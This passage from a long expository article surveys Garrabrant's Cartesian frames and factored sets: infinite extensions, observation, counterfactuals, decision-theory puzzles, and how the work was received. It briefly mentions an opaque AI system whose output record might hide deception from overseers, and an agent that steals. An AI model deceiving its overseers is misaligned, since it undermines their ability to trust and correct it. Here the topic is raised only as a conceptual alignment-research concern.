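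Orthogonality and "before" keep their definitions from the finite case, and the five rules still hold. Two results need new proofs. The first is that the history of several variables together, even infinitely many, is the union of their histories. The second is the lemma behind the contraction rule. One can condition only on *closed* sets, which contain the limits of all their convergent sequences.

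The topology also limits the possible factorizations. Diffractor proves that S must have the same topology as the product of its factors, so a factorization can only use a product structure that the space already has. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 can be factored in infinitely many ways as a bare set, because it has as many elements as a square, but it has only the trivial factorization as a topological space. This makes the choice of factors less arbitrary, but only because the modeller has already decided which elements are close together.

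The restriction rules out many of the most ordinary variables, although Garrabrant had set out to count every partition as a variable. If S is a range of temperatures, "is it warmer than 20 degrees?" is not a variable, because no continuous function on an interval takes exactly two values. On infinite bit sequences, a yes-or-no variable can depend on only finitely many bits.

Diffractor proves only one direction of the fundamental theorem, that orthogonal variables are independent:

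$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

If Z is a continuous quantity such as temperature, each exact value z usually has probability zero, so both sides are zero whether or not X and Y are related. Diffractor would have liked a version for conditional probabilities, which would avoid this problem.

A variant of Garrabrant's second example refutes the converse, which Diffractor thought was fairly plausible. Let Z be the variable that gives the whole sequence of bits but doesn't distinguish all zeros from all ones. Diffractor's rules allow this variable, since merging two points leaves the quotient Hausdorff. If we learn that the sequence is one of those two, each bit determines all the others, so the histories of the first and second bits both contain every bit. The two bits are therefore not orthogonal given Z. But in every distribution that makes the factors independent,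 at least one of the two sequences has probability zero, so Z determines both bits with probability 1, and they are independent given Z.

Without conditioning, the converse does hold. If one factor can change both X and Y, continuity implies that it can still do so after we fix all but finitely many of the other factors. We can then limit the remaining factors to a few values each, and the finite theorem gives a distribution in which X and Y are dependent.

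### Whether the conjecture is settled

Garrabrant's conjecture concerns finitely many factors, and the first progress was on countable sets. A countable set can't have infinitely many factors, because even two-valued factors would then have uncountably many combinations. Diffractor reports that Daniel Filan, with help from a researcher known as TurnTrout, independently extended all the results to countable sets, including the fundamental theorem. The polynomials become power series with infinitely many terms, but the variables in each term still come from only finitely many factors.

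For larger sets, the harder direction follows from the finite theorem. Suppose X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent, including those in which each factor takes only finitely many values. For each selection of finitely many values per factor, the finite theorem gives a division of the factors into two groups, one that generates X given z and one that generates Y given z. A division that works for a selection also works for any smaller selection inside it. Since there are only finitely many divisions, if each failed for some selection, we could combine those selections into a single finite one for which no division worked, contradicting the finite theorem. So some division works for every selection, and therefore for the whole set.

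This argument uses distributions concentrated on a few values. Someone who models temperature with a bell curve would want to exclude them, because the curve gives each exact temperature probability zero. Conditioning then requires more care, as Matthias Mayer showed with a counterexample in an October 2023 forum post tagged *Finite Factored Sets*.

In Mayer's example, each factor takes a value in one of two separate intervals. Learning Z leaves four possible points, one for each combination of intervals, at the corners of a rectangle. In the finite theory, this would make the factors orthogonal given Z, and therefore independent.

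But the exact value of Z has probability zero, so we calculate the corners' probabilities by assuming only that Z is close to that value. This leaves a small patch around each corner, and the patches can differ in size because Z may change faster near some corners than others. With both factors uniformly distributed, there is a value of Z for which three corners have probability 16/63 and the fourth has 15/63. Independence fails here because it requires both pairs of opposite corners to have the same product of probabilities, and the products are (16 × 15)/63² and (16 × 16)/63².

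Exact histories are also a problem here. Each single value of Z has probability zero, so we can drop a factor from the history at any one value without changing any probability. But if we did this at every value, the remaining factors would no longer be enough.

The solution is to decide in advance which events have probability zero and to ignore differences confined to them. In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer starts with a family of independent random quantities and considers every other distribution that keeps them independent and gives probability zero to at least the same events. Histories then exist, the semigraphoid axioms hold, and the fundamental theorem is true in both directions. The theory covers any number of factors and every *measurable* variable, meaning one whose values correspond to events with well-defined probabilities. It therefore covers the variable for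 whether the temperature is above 20 degrees, which Diffractor's theory excludes.

Garrabrant's two examples no longer cause problems. If the bits are fair, all three yes-or-no variables in the examples are constant with probability 1, so their histories are empty. However, histories now depend on which events we ignore. If the nth bit is instead 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, the all-zero sequence has a probability of about 29%, and the history of "every bit is 0" contains every bit.

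Garrabrant didn't specify which distributions his conjecture was about. If they include distributions concentrated on finitely many values, the reduction to the finite theorem settles the conjecture. If the events with probability zero are fixed in advance, Mayer's theorem settles it for a modified notion of history. Mayer's theorem also covers infinitely many factors.

### Real numbers, continuous time and physics

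The infinite theory matters partly because measurements are often real numbers. In a forum comment, Mayer gives the example of data points that lie almost on the diagonal of a graph, from which we might want to infer another variable. With real numbers, we ask how far apart two values are instead of whether two bits agree. If a thermometer's error is independent of the true temperature, the argument used for two bits puts the temperature before the reading. We could round everything to whole degrees and use the finite theory, but the rounded error would usually no longer be exactly independent of the rounded temperature.

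Garrabrant is mainly interested in continuous time. A causal graph connects each variable to its direct causes, but in continuous time there is no last moment before a given one. In a factored set, the relation "before" doesn't need direct causes, and any partition can be a variable, so one can keep looking for further variables between two others.

A commenter on *Countably Factored Spaces* noted that countably many factors are enough for something like continuous time, in which another moment lies between any two. For example, take one factor for each fraction q, and let the state at time t consist of all factors with q ≤ t. Since there is a fraction between any two times, each state has a different history, and earlier states come strictly before later ones.

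Common models of continuous randomness don't fit this pattern. In Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle's random motion, movements in separate periods are independent however short the periods are. Suppose each period's movement depended on its own set of factors. If we halved a period, each of its factors would belong to one half or the other. Repeated halving would narrow a factor's influence to a single instant, but the particle doesn't move in a single instant, so the factor would have no influence. No single choice of factors therefore works for every division of time into periods, though we can choose factors that work for any one division.

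Garrabrant also hopes that the infinite theory will offer a new way of looking at physics. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that physics resembles a continuous version of Pearl's causal diagrams. The obvious continuous counterpart of the Game of Life example would use the starting value of a physical field at each point in space as a factor. That would require uncountably many factors, which Mayer's theory allows but Diffractor's doesn't. However, factors must be independent, and physical fields usually vary smoothly, so their values at nearby points are too closely related to serve as factors.

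## Observation, counterfactuals and circular decisions in factored sets

If a factored set model of a set of worlds has two factors, each element of its underlying set S is a pair of values, so the model's function takes pairs to worlds, as a Cartesian frame does. Garrabrant describes such a model as in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. A frame and its dual therefore give the same model. The match has small exceptions because a factor needs at least two values, whereas a frame's agent or environment may have only one option.

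For the person who can't see the weather, the factors are the umbrella decision and the weather, and each of the four elements is a different world. For the person with a window, the factors are the choice among four policies and the weather, so S has eight elements, two for each world.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a multiplicative subagent using a function on three sets, which gives a model with three factors. For Alice's meal, the factors are the picker's plan, the planner's decision and the weather, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 elements. The picker is one factor, and Alice is the picker and the planner together. Moving the planner into Alice's environment and back only regroups the factors. In frames, doing the same created environments in which the weather responded to Alice's plans, because the picker's frame, unlike the three-factor model, doesn't record that the planner and the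 weather are separate.

In his interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggested another way to define subagents in a factored set. Let W be the partition of S by resulting world, at whatever level of detail matters to us. Then C is a subagent of D if

$$C \perp W \mid D.$$

In other words, C affects the world only through what D does. Once we know that Alice ate curry, learning which restaurant the picker had in reserve tells us nothing more about the world. Unlike the relation between frames, this condition stays the same if we swap C and W, and Garrabrant conceded that the translation might lose something.

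### Observing an event

Garrabrant also carries observation over to factored sets, in a part of his paper that he calls much more speculative than the rest. Let A be a partition that represents an agent's options, and let E be an event. A *observes* E with respect to W if

$$A \perp \{E, \text{not } E\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \perp W \mid \text{not } E.$$

The agent's choice must not affect whether E holds, and if E fails, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. This definition requires that an agent can't control what it observes, which was a theorem in Cartesian frames.

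E doesn't have to be true. The definition describes when an agent can safely assume E, and a short calculation explains why this is safe. Suppose the agent's values depend only on W, and let V(a) be the average value of the outcome if it takes option a. Given both conditions,

$$V(a) = P(E)\,V(a \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,V(\text{not } E).$$

Only V(a | E) depends on the option, so if E has any chance of being true, the option that is best assuming E is also best overall.

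We can split the policy of the person with a window into two factors, what to do in rain and what to do in sun. The decision for rain observes rain, because it doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference in sun. The whole policy doesn't observe rain, because part of it matters in sun. Garrabrant therefore says that an agent observes a *variable* if its choice doesn't affect the variable and splits into parts, one for each value, where each part makes no difference under any other value. Of the two people, only the one with a window observes the weather in this sense.

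### Transparent boxes and a costly coin

Gary Drescher's *transparent Newcomb problem* lets you see inside both of Newcomb's boxes. The small one still contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the big box if it expected you to take only that box on finding it full, and otherwise left it empty. If you find the big box full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, $1,000 more than taking the big one alone. But if the predictor is reliable, people who would take both rarely find the big box full.

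Let A be what you would do if the big box were full, and let E be the event that it is full. A affects E through the prediction, so you don't observe that the box is full, even though you are looking at the money. The other condition holds, because if the box is empty, what you would have done with a full one makes no difference to what you get.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the conditions fail the other way round. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn this only after the coin has landed tails.

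| | heads | tails | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **pay if asked** | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| **refuse if asked** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Your choice doesn't affect the coin. But it does affect what you would have received on heads, so you don't observe tails.

Such cases can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* gives an equivalent game in which Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses encourage him to be honest, and he reasons well about Alice. If she shows her low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. When she holds a low card, showing it looks best, but a policy of showing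 low cards makes her lose more on high ones, so by Garrabrant's definition she doesn't observe that her card is low.

### Whether this is observation

The definition differs from the ordinary meaning of "observe" in both directions. Alice sees her card, but under the definition she doesn't observe it. Now suppose you write a letter that a friend will open only if it rains next week, and you don't care about the letter otherwise. What you write doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference if it stays dry. Your choice of words therefore counts as observing rain, although you make it a week early and may never learn whether it rained.

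The definition is better treated as a stipulation and judged by the calculation above, which shows that an agent can safely treat a fact as settled when the two conditions hold. But the calculation relies on the disputed view that an option should be judged by its average over every possibility, including those the agent has already ruled out. One reader of Nesov's post objected that the coin had already landed tails and the game would not be repeated, so paying could no longer earn anyone $10,000. Someone who takes this view will keep the $100 and say that they observed tails. The definition gives them no reason to change their mind, because it assumes the view they reject.

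The definition is also very strict. Another reader imagined an opposite predictor, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. If you meet the opposite predictor with probability p and Nesov's otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars on average and refusing is worth 10,000p. Refusing is therefore better once p is above about 33%. But your choice matters whichever predictor you meet, so by the definition you can't observe which one it is, even if p is one in a trillion.

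Garrabrant suggests that an agent could adopt orthogonality as a simplifying assumption when it is only approximately true, but he doesn't specify how close the approximation must be. Based on the calculation, one possible measure is the probability that E fails multiplied by how much the choice would matter if it did. For the opposite predictor, with a one-in-a-trillion chance that E fails, this is a millionth of a cent.

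### Counterfactuals as surgery

These puzzles depend on what would have happened if something had been different. Factored sets can express this with the chimera function, which combines some factors of one element with the remaining factors of another. Garrabrant interprets χ_C(s, t) as starting from t, the way things are, and changing the factors in C to the values they have in s. Everything that depends on those factors changes with them.

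To apply this surgery to a variable X, we have to change the factors in its history. The result is clear if the value of X determines the value of each of these factors. In that case, Garrabrant calls X *counterfactable*, and X is the common refinement of the factors in its history. So the only counterfactable variables are single factors, combinations of whole factors, and the trivial partition, which has no factors to change.

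Suppose Leo drove to work today. One factor is whether he travels by car, bus or bicycle, and another is whether his sister wants to borrow the car. He would have been late by bus but not by bicycle.

| | is he late? | can his sister use the car? |
|---|---|---|
| **car** | no | no |
| **bus** | yes | yes |
| **bicycle** | no | yes |

The question "Would Leo have been late if he hadn't driven?" has no definite answer, because the variable "did Leo drive?" is too coarse. Its history contains only his means of transport, but "no" covers both the bus and the bicycle. He is late if we copy the transport factor from an element where he takes the bus, and on time if we copy it from one where he cycles. "What if he had taken the bus?" has a definite answer because it specifies the means of transport.

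If all we care about is whether his sister gets to borrow the car, the coarse question is good enough. For such cases, Garrabrant defines a weaker notion. X is *counterfactable relative to W* if

$$\textstyle\bigvee h(X) \perp W \mid X,$$

where the symbol ⋁ stands for the common refinement. Once we know whether Leo drove, how exactly he travelled makes no further difference to whether his sister can borrow the car. We can therefore fill in the missing detail however we like.

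### Two theories of choice

Garrabrant developed this idea in his November 2022 post "Counterfactability" and applied it to a long-running dispute in decision theory. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, while *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what you should expect on learning that you did it. Garrabrant shows that both can be described as replacing a coarse event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and comes no later, then performing the surgery on the more specific event.

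In the eight-element model of the noisy line, the sent bit is 1 with probability 60% and the line flips 20% of bits. The causal and evidential versions differ on what would have happened if the received bit had been 1. The causal version makes the line output 1 regardless of the sent bit, which still has a 60% chance of being 1. The evidential version picks values for all three factors from the combinations that make the received bit 1, in proportion to their probabilities, so the sent bit is 1 with probability 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. If the counterfactual instead changes the sent bit, which is already a factor, the two versions agree about everything that follows.

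Garrabrant thinks both methods choose the specific event badly. In a prisoner's dilemma with someone who thinks much as you do, part of your decision comes from reasoning you share with them, and part is particular to you. What they would do if you cooperated depends on which part we imagine changing. He believes the answer depends on the details of how the agent thinks, but he gives no method for finding it. Framing the dispute this way gives the two sides a common question, which more specific event they have in mind, but doesn't settle the answer.

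A reader pointed out that almost everything that has ever happened on Earth could have affected last night's weather in Vermont, so the weather's history is enormous. Imagining a snowstorm there might then require specifying nearly the whole past. Replies suggested taking earlier events as given, which shrinks the histories, and using a coarse description of the world. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one could condition on everything that happened before the players entered their cells. This requires a conditional version of counterfactability, which the post doesn't work out.

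Garrabrant also draws an analogy with overseeing an opaque machine learning system. If the system's output were good, we would learn nothing more about the things we care about by also knowing the output's history. He proposes having the system attach notes to its output until this is true. A reader pointed out that a complete record of the computation would meet this standard but wouldn't help anyone who couldn't tell which part of it revealed deception.

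### Decisions that seem to go in circles

When Mia goes to the bakery because she expects to come home with bread, the bread seems to come both before and after her decision. MIRI's *Saving Time* proposes to remove such loops by separating the effects from the agent's model of them. The model, which is a coarser version of the effects, comes before the decision, and the effects come after it.

Causal graphs make this hard to express. The detailed outcome determines the coarse one, so the natural arrow runs the wrong way, from the effects to the model. In a factored set, the history of a coarse variable is contained in the history of any finer variable that determines it, so the coarse variable can never come after the finer one.

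For example, the factors could be whether the bakery has bread, whether Mia feels lazy, and the traffic. Mia goes to the bakery only if it has bread and she doesn't feel lazy.

| variable | history |
|---|---|
| **Mia's model: there is bread at the bakery** | bread |
| **whether she goes** | bread, laziness |
| **everything that happens** | bread, laziness, traffic |

Each variable is strictly before the next, and the last one determines the first. There is no loop.

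But the model in this example covers only a part of the outcome that Mia can't change. If she instead predicts "I will come home with bread", the prediction is true exactly when she goes, so it has the same history as her decision, and each is before the other. In general, if a model comes strictly before a decision, the decision depends on some factor that the model doesn't, and changing that factor can't change the model. Such a model can contain "if I go, there will be bread", but it can't track what the agent will actually do.

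Filan objected that people's models are sometimes wrong, so what they expect isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant replied that the two may still be exactly related in a high-level description that leaves out the errors. If the description includes the errors, an ordinary causal graph can often handle the case, with arrows from the facts to the model, the model to the decision, and the decision to the outcome.

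Garrabrant thinks abstraction is most needed where agents reason about each other. He thinks the ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor has no real loop. "What you do" is a single variable that determines both the prediction and the choice, and the problem only feels circular because the prediction physically happens first. A loop could arise if you can also simulate the predictor, see what it expects of you, and do the opposite. But your simulation is part of your own computation and can't contain every step of it, so what you see must be a coarser version of what you do.

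*Saving Time* describes a similar case in which two programs play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem both proofs exist, so both programs cooperate, and each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant suggests that a model should place an abstract proof of cooperation before the detailed run of either program, but he doesn't construct the factored set. Building one is difficult because the programs are deterministic. If we count only logically possible outcomes, nothing about them can vary, and every variable has an empty history.

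### Conditional time and logical facts

Garrabrant also defines an order that depends on what we take as given. X is *before Y given E* if

$$h(X \mid E) \subseteq h(Y \mid E).$$

This order can reverse the original one. In the two-envelope example, the pair of amounts depends on both dice, and Ann's amount depends on both dice and the coin, so the pair comes strictly before Ann's amount. Given that the coin landed heads, Ann's amount depends only on the first die, so it comes strictly before the pair.

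Garrabrant isn't sure whether conditional time has any philosophical importance, but he told Filan he hopes it could help define agents. He used to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's plans, but this makes less sense in a theory designed to remove such loops. He said he was more confused about how to define agents than he had been before factored sets. Perhaps agents are systems in which different versions of time disagree, as when wanting to eat later leads someone to drive to the shop now. Disagreement alone doesn't seem to be enough, since it also occurs in the envelope example, where nobody plans anything.

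Another aim is *logical causality*, an order among mathematical facts in which, for instance, a proof comes before the behaviour of a program. Garrabrant hoped to infer this order from the probabilities that logical induction provides. He now thinks using causal graphs for this was doomed, because so many logical statements determine one another. Factored sets allow such variables, but four equally likely possibilities are still an obstacle. For example, the four combinations of odd and even are about equally likely for someone who hasn't calculated two distant digits of π.

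Even without this obstacle, it isn't clear which reasoner's order the method would find. Once a reasoner has proved a statement, they assign it probability 1 and it no longer varies, so its history is empty. The inferred order would change as the reasoner learned more mathematics.

### How much of embedded agency this covers

*Embedded Agency* collects the problems of an agent that is part of its world, and the two formalisms contribute most to those about how to divide up the world. Frames let us compare different boundaries around an agent, and factored sets let us move a boundary by regrouping factors. Both describe how an agent's parts combine, but neither identifies which part of the world is an agent. They make that step explicit, but we still have to do it ourselves. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we have already done most of the work of identifying the agent when we state a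 decision problem with a gap for it to fill.

Finite factored sets also address part of the problem of describing one world at several levels. Garrabrant proposes that Y is a good abstraction of X if X ⊥ W | Y, so that someone who thinks only in terms of Y misses nothing they care about. This has the same form as his condition for subagents. But Demski and Garrabrant want to know what to do when models at different levels contradict each other, or when something a person values turns out not to exist in a better model. A factored set can't represent such contradictions, because its variables are all functions on one set.

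For counterfactuals about an agent's own actions, factored sets mostly restate the difficulty, though sometimes in a useful way. One proposed remedy for the agent choosing between $5 and $10 is to have it occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not hold it against the agent, but an agent that stole habitually wouldn't get the job. In Garrabrant's later terms, "the agent steals" is too coarse, since it covers both the accident and the habit. This explains why the experiment misleads the agent, but the agent still has to work out what the habit would lead to.

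The definition of observation has a similar limit. It identifies cases in which an agent shouldn't simply act on what it sees. Under *updateless decision theory*, a proposal for such cases, the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. That requires the earlier self to have foreseen every possible situation, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

Neither formalism addresses limited computation. Both start from a complete set of possibilities, but the set an agent has the computing power to consider may not include the truth. An agent may also know the laws of its world without being able to work out their consequences. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Cartesian frames don't include probabilities, and factored sets assume that the probabilities are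 given.

Self-reference causes a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to map the final route of a road while the builders read each draft and choose a route that makes it wrong, so no map can be accurate. A factored set can represent the route as a function of the map, but this doesn't determine what the mapmaker should believe. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a separate construction, *reflective oracles*, which avoids such paradoxes by giving random answers where a definite one would lead to contradiction. It still assumes unlimited computing power.

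The formalisms help least with problems about goals. An agent that learns or builds a successor needs to trust the later agent without predicting everything it will do. A frame can represent the later agent as a subagent of the earlier one, but this describes only the later agent's options. Frames have the same limitation with conflicts inside an agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn against a house-building system that creates a part which cares only about stairs. A frame can list what the stair-builder can do within the team, but it can't express that the stair-builder has a different goal from the rest.

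## How the two theories were received and what was built on them

Garrabrant set a standard for the success of Cartesian frames in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He hoped that a fair number of people on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, would come to find frames as natural to use as the *cybernetic agent model*, the usual model with inputs and outputs. He intended frames to replace that model. He also wanted collaborators, and the posts were partly a test of whether the mathematics could convey a new perspective he had found on his MIRI colleagues' research.

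### What the work was for

In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant says his main motivation is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He tries to do this by working out how to align advanced AI, which he approaches by trying to become less confused about agency and optimisation.

When Filan asked in 2021 how factored sets fit into this plan, Garrabrant said he sometimes thought the work wouldn't be useful and he should do something else. At other times, he noticed that more practical questions ran into the same confusions. His example was *myopia*, the idea of building an AI system that optimises locally and doesn't look far ahead. He wanted a better understanding of time and of the boundary between agent and environment so that he could say what this means.

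Filan suggested a simpler solution, using physical time and building a system that optimises only for the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that we generally can't tell by looking at a system whether it is doing that. This is a real obstacle, but it concerns detecting a system's goals, and neither formalism has a method for that.

Garrabrant thought the strongest case for factored sets was that they are also a theory of which concepts to use. In the "grue" example, one can tell from the probabilities that the symbols are being described in the wrong terms. He suggested that people who study a neural network one neuron at a time may be making the same mistake, because the neurons could be scrambled versions of more basic variables.

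Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a system actually uses, but he agreed there was a gap to fill. For example, Chris Olah and his collaborators had used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for important combinations of neurons. As far as Filan could tell, they chose it because it gave good results, without a theory of why it should. Garrabrant didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to neural networks. He called the result about grue a proof of concept and said he had stumbled on it while working on embedded agency.

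### Reviews

Rohin Shah's newsletter reviewed Cartesian frames favourably in 2020. People in AI safety had been discussing where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment for some time, and he thought Cartesian frames were the first good formalisation of the question. He had already liked the idea that observing something means being able to base decisions on it, but he hadn't realised that this requires the environment to have full control over the thing observed.

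Shah judges foundational theories by whether their key results can be explained without difficult notation. Cartesian frames mostly passed this test, since he could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems even though he had skipped most of the proofs. The general definition of a subagent did not pass, and he left it out of his summary. He also warned readers not to expect a result that would let them find agents inside a neural network.

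Rohin Shah's 2021 review of factored sets was more reserved about what the theory had achieved. He named two motivations, causal inference with learned features and embedded agency, and noted that nobody had yet applied the theory to either, apart from a few small examples of inference. He could follow each step of the fundamental theorem's proof but had little intuition for why the theorem is true. Mayer's later proof makes the reason easier to see.

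Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, gave the *Introduction* a vote of +9 in the site's review of posts from 2020 and wrote that it had changed how he thought about his own life. He concluded from it that you have more agency the more facts you can force to be true, and that you give up agency when you treat a constraint as fixed. He didn't understand the mathematics on his first few readings, but some examples later made it clear. This conclusion about agency relies only on the definition of an ensurable property, one of the simplest parts of the theory.

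Oliver Habryka, who also works on LessWrong, wrote in a review of *Finite Factored Sets* that he had thought about factored sets a good deal over a year or two but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, but suspected that his dislike of combinatorics had something to do with it.

Garrabrant told Filan about an example in which he could infer an order using factored sets, but he too still pictured it as a causal graph. This seemed to him a bad sign, though a weak one for such a new theory. He also found conditional orthogonality harder to picture than d-separation, where one can imagine information flowing along a path until something blocks it.

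### Whether to keep the graphs

Paul Christiano thought graphs would have made the theory easier to learn. In the comments on the talk, he described two changes that turn ordinary causal models into factored sets. The first is to use a *bipartite graph*, with independent sources of randomness on one side, observed variables on the other, and arrows only from the sources to the variables. The second is to let variables be exact functions of the nodes that point to them. He considered Garrabrant's emphasis on starting from a bare set "basically a red herring".

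Garrabrant conceded that his surprise at finding no entry for factorizations in the encyclopedia of integer sequences had influenced the presentation. For researchers who learn causal structure from data, he might begin the way Christiano suggested, but he would eventually drop the bipartite graphs. He thought they seemed natural only in comparison with Pearl's theory, and Christiano agreed. Garrabrant was also interested in uses other than inferring an order from data. Another reader, Koen Holtman, saw merit in the name "factored sets" because it draws attention to splitting the world into variables, and different splits can lead to very different causal graphs.

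The bipartite graph also has a technical limitation. It shows every variable's history before we learn anything, but we need the functions themselves to work out which variables are orthogonal afterwards. Suppose the factors are two coin tosses. The variable "do the coins match?" and the variable that records both results each have arrows from both coins, so their graphs are the same. But the coins are orthogonal if we learn both results, because nothing is left to vary, and not orthogonal if we learn only that they match, because each coin then determines the other. With d-separation, one graph is enough both before and after we learn something.

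A graph with a node for every variable would also be too large to draw. Garrabrant told Filan that ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations, and every partition of those combinations is a variable in his theory. A graph of a few selected variables is still a good way to explain an example, as long as the reader knows it is a selection.

### Doubts about the foundations

One reader of the talk asked why anyone should think of observations as functions of hidden, independent factors, when we could just propose a set of probability distributions that might fit the data. Garrabrant didn't see why his theorem needed more motivation than the corresponding theorem about d-separation. Christiano's comparison supports him, because an ordinary causal model can also be written with an independent source of noise for each variable. But Pearl's graphs also predict the effects of interventions.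 Factored sets don't yet do this, so they rely more heavily on the assumption that independent factors are a good description.

Another reader thought the trouble with four equally likely outcomes might mean that something fundamental needed to change. The reader compared it to a problem with eigenvectors, the vectors whose direction a matrix preserves. Two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues have fixed directions, but if they have the same eigenvalue, every vector in the plane they span is an eigenvector. The matrix then determines the plane, but the choice of any particular pair of eigenvectors in it is arbitrary.

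Four equally likely two-bit strings have a similar ambiguity, since any two of the three pairwise independent variables could serve as the factors. By analogy, a better theory might return all the possible factorizations instead of choosing one. Garrabrant's symmetries for factored sets could be a step in this direction, but they are still only a proposal.

### What other people built

Ramana Kumar, who found the counterexample to Garrabrant's claim about sums, set out to formalise Cartesian frames in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But his formalisation required all the frames over a given set of worlds to form a set, which is impossible if any set can serve as an agent's options.

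To see why, suppose there were a set O of all frames over W. For each subset of O, we can construct a frame whose agent options are the members of that subset. Different subsets give different frames, so O would have at least as many members as subsets, which Cantor proved is impossible for any set.

Kumar asked whether much would be lost by allowing only finite frames. This restriction avoids the contradiction, because an infinite set has no more finite subsets than it has members. If W is also finite, operations on finite frames always produce finite frames. For example, the environments of a tensor are the morphisms between two frames, and there are only finitely many morphisms between two finite frames. Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite frames. A later version with randomised strategies might need infinite sets of options, and he expected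 to add continuity conditions in that case.

In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described how to see Cartesian frames as *generalised models*, a formalism of his own for which he had already defined a category. He translated between the two theories but didn't apply either of them to a new problem.

Frames also came up in a discussion of *boundaries* that Andrew Critch began in 2022. One of his posts defines a boundary using a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that makes the inside and outside of a system independent once we know their values. *Boundaries vs Frames* compares this with a frame, which it describes as a way of factoring all possible states into an independent inside and outside. Frames are more general, because every boundary can be recast as a frame, but only frames that follow an existing division of the world into objects correspond to boundaries.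 Boundaries are easier to locate if we already know what the objects are.

The most productive line of work on factored sets began with an illustrated introduction that Magdalena Wache published in December 2022 and described as a distillation of existing work. Within nine days it had 148 points on the forum, more than the 137 that Garrabrant's talk had received in a year and a half. A moderator praised it but found the pictures less helpful towards the end, where it covered causal inference. Wache then began developing the theory, which led to *Factored Space Models* two years later.

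Garrabrant had told Filan which projects he hoped others would take up. Diffractor and Mayer made progress on the infinite case, but not on the applications to physics that Garrabrant hoped would follow. Several readers sketched a version in category theory. One noted that a partition amounts to a function from S onto a set of labels, and tried to derive factorizations by reversing the arrows.

His plans changed. The page that collects his posts on *Finite Factored Sets* includes a promise of future writing on embedded agency, and he told Filan that he didn't expect to work much with probability. He did publish on observation in 2021 and on counterfactuals in 2022, but the largest later work he contributed to, the 2024 paper, is mainly about probability distributions and how factored sets compare with causal graphs.

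### How often people refer to frames

A list of links to the *Introduction* gives a rough measure of how far frames spread within the community Garrabrant was writing for. Leaving out comments and the other posts in his series, it contains 27 posts up to November 2025:

| year | posts that link to the *Introduction* |
|---|---|
| **2020** | 4 |
| **2021** | 10 |
| **2022** | 8 |
| **2023** | 3 |
| **2024** | 1 |
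| **2025** | 1 |

Five of these posts are about LessWrong's annual review or the book based on it, and four are about boundaries. Others announce talks or survey the field.

A link on the list doesn't show that somebody used the theory, and an academic paper that cites the work wouldn't appear there. People interested in Garrabrant's later ideas would also be more likely to link to factored sets than to frames. Still, if frames had become as standard a tool as the cybernetic agent model, the number of links would probably have grown or at least held steady. It fell, so Garrabrant doesn't seem to have got the community of users he hoped for.

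### Why frames and factored sets didn't spread further

The timing may explain why little was built on frames. The last post in the series appeared in November 2020, and by June 2021 Garrabrant was telling Filan that he had been dissatisfied with frames when he finished them. Anyone thinking of building on frames had reason to wait for their replacement. Frames also give no way to calculate which option to choose.

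The lack of an efficient algorithm is probably the largest obstacle for factored sets, at least among people who work with data. When a reader asked for open problems in combinatorics, Garrabrant listed writing an efficient program for small examples, a task he described as very intractable by default.

He also explained why there must be a limit on model size that would make the problem decidable, although he didn't know how to calculate it. We can treat two models as the same if they agree on which combinations of histories and conditional histories are empty. Models of a finite set of outcomes then differ in only finitely many ways, so beyond some size, larger models add nothing new. Garrabrant also asked whether the five rules for conditional orthogonality, applied to a complete list of which variables are orthogonal, are enough to guarantee that some model fits the list. If they are,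 a computer could test consistency without searching for a model.

The unfamiliar mathematics is also part of the explanation. Filan complained about the lack of pictures and about having to think about sets of sets of sets of sets. Garrabrant had already worked out much of a version in category theory, but he trusted his taste less there and kept changing things. He also wanted a presentation that anyone who knows what a set is could follow. The response to Wache's pictures suggests that many people were interested but needed a different explanation. But a better explanation wouldn't necessarily have led them to use the theory, since Habryka had spent considerable time on it and still preferred graphs.

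Few people have worked on either theory. Garrabrant did most of his thinking alone in the year before the interview, and said this had been good for him because he tended to average his views with those of the people around him. In 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and parted ways with its agent foundations team, so the work lost the institution where it had started. But limited interest is also partly why there are few researchers, and having few researchers in turn limits interest. Pearl's theory attracted researchers because they could use it on their own problems.

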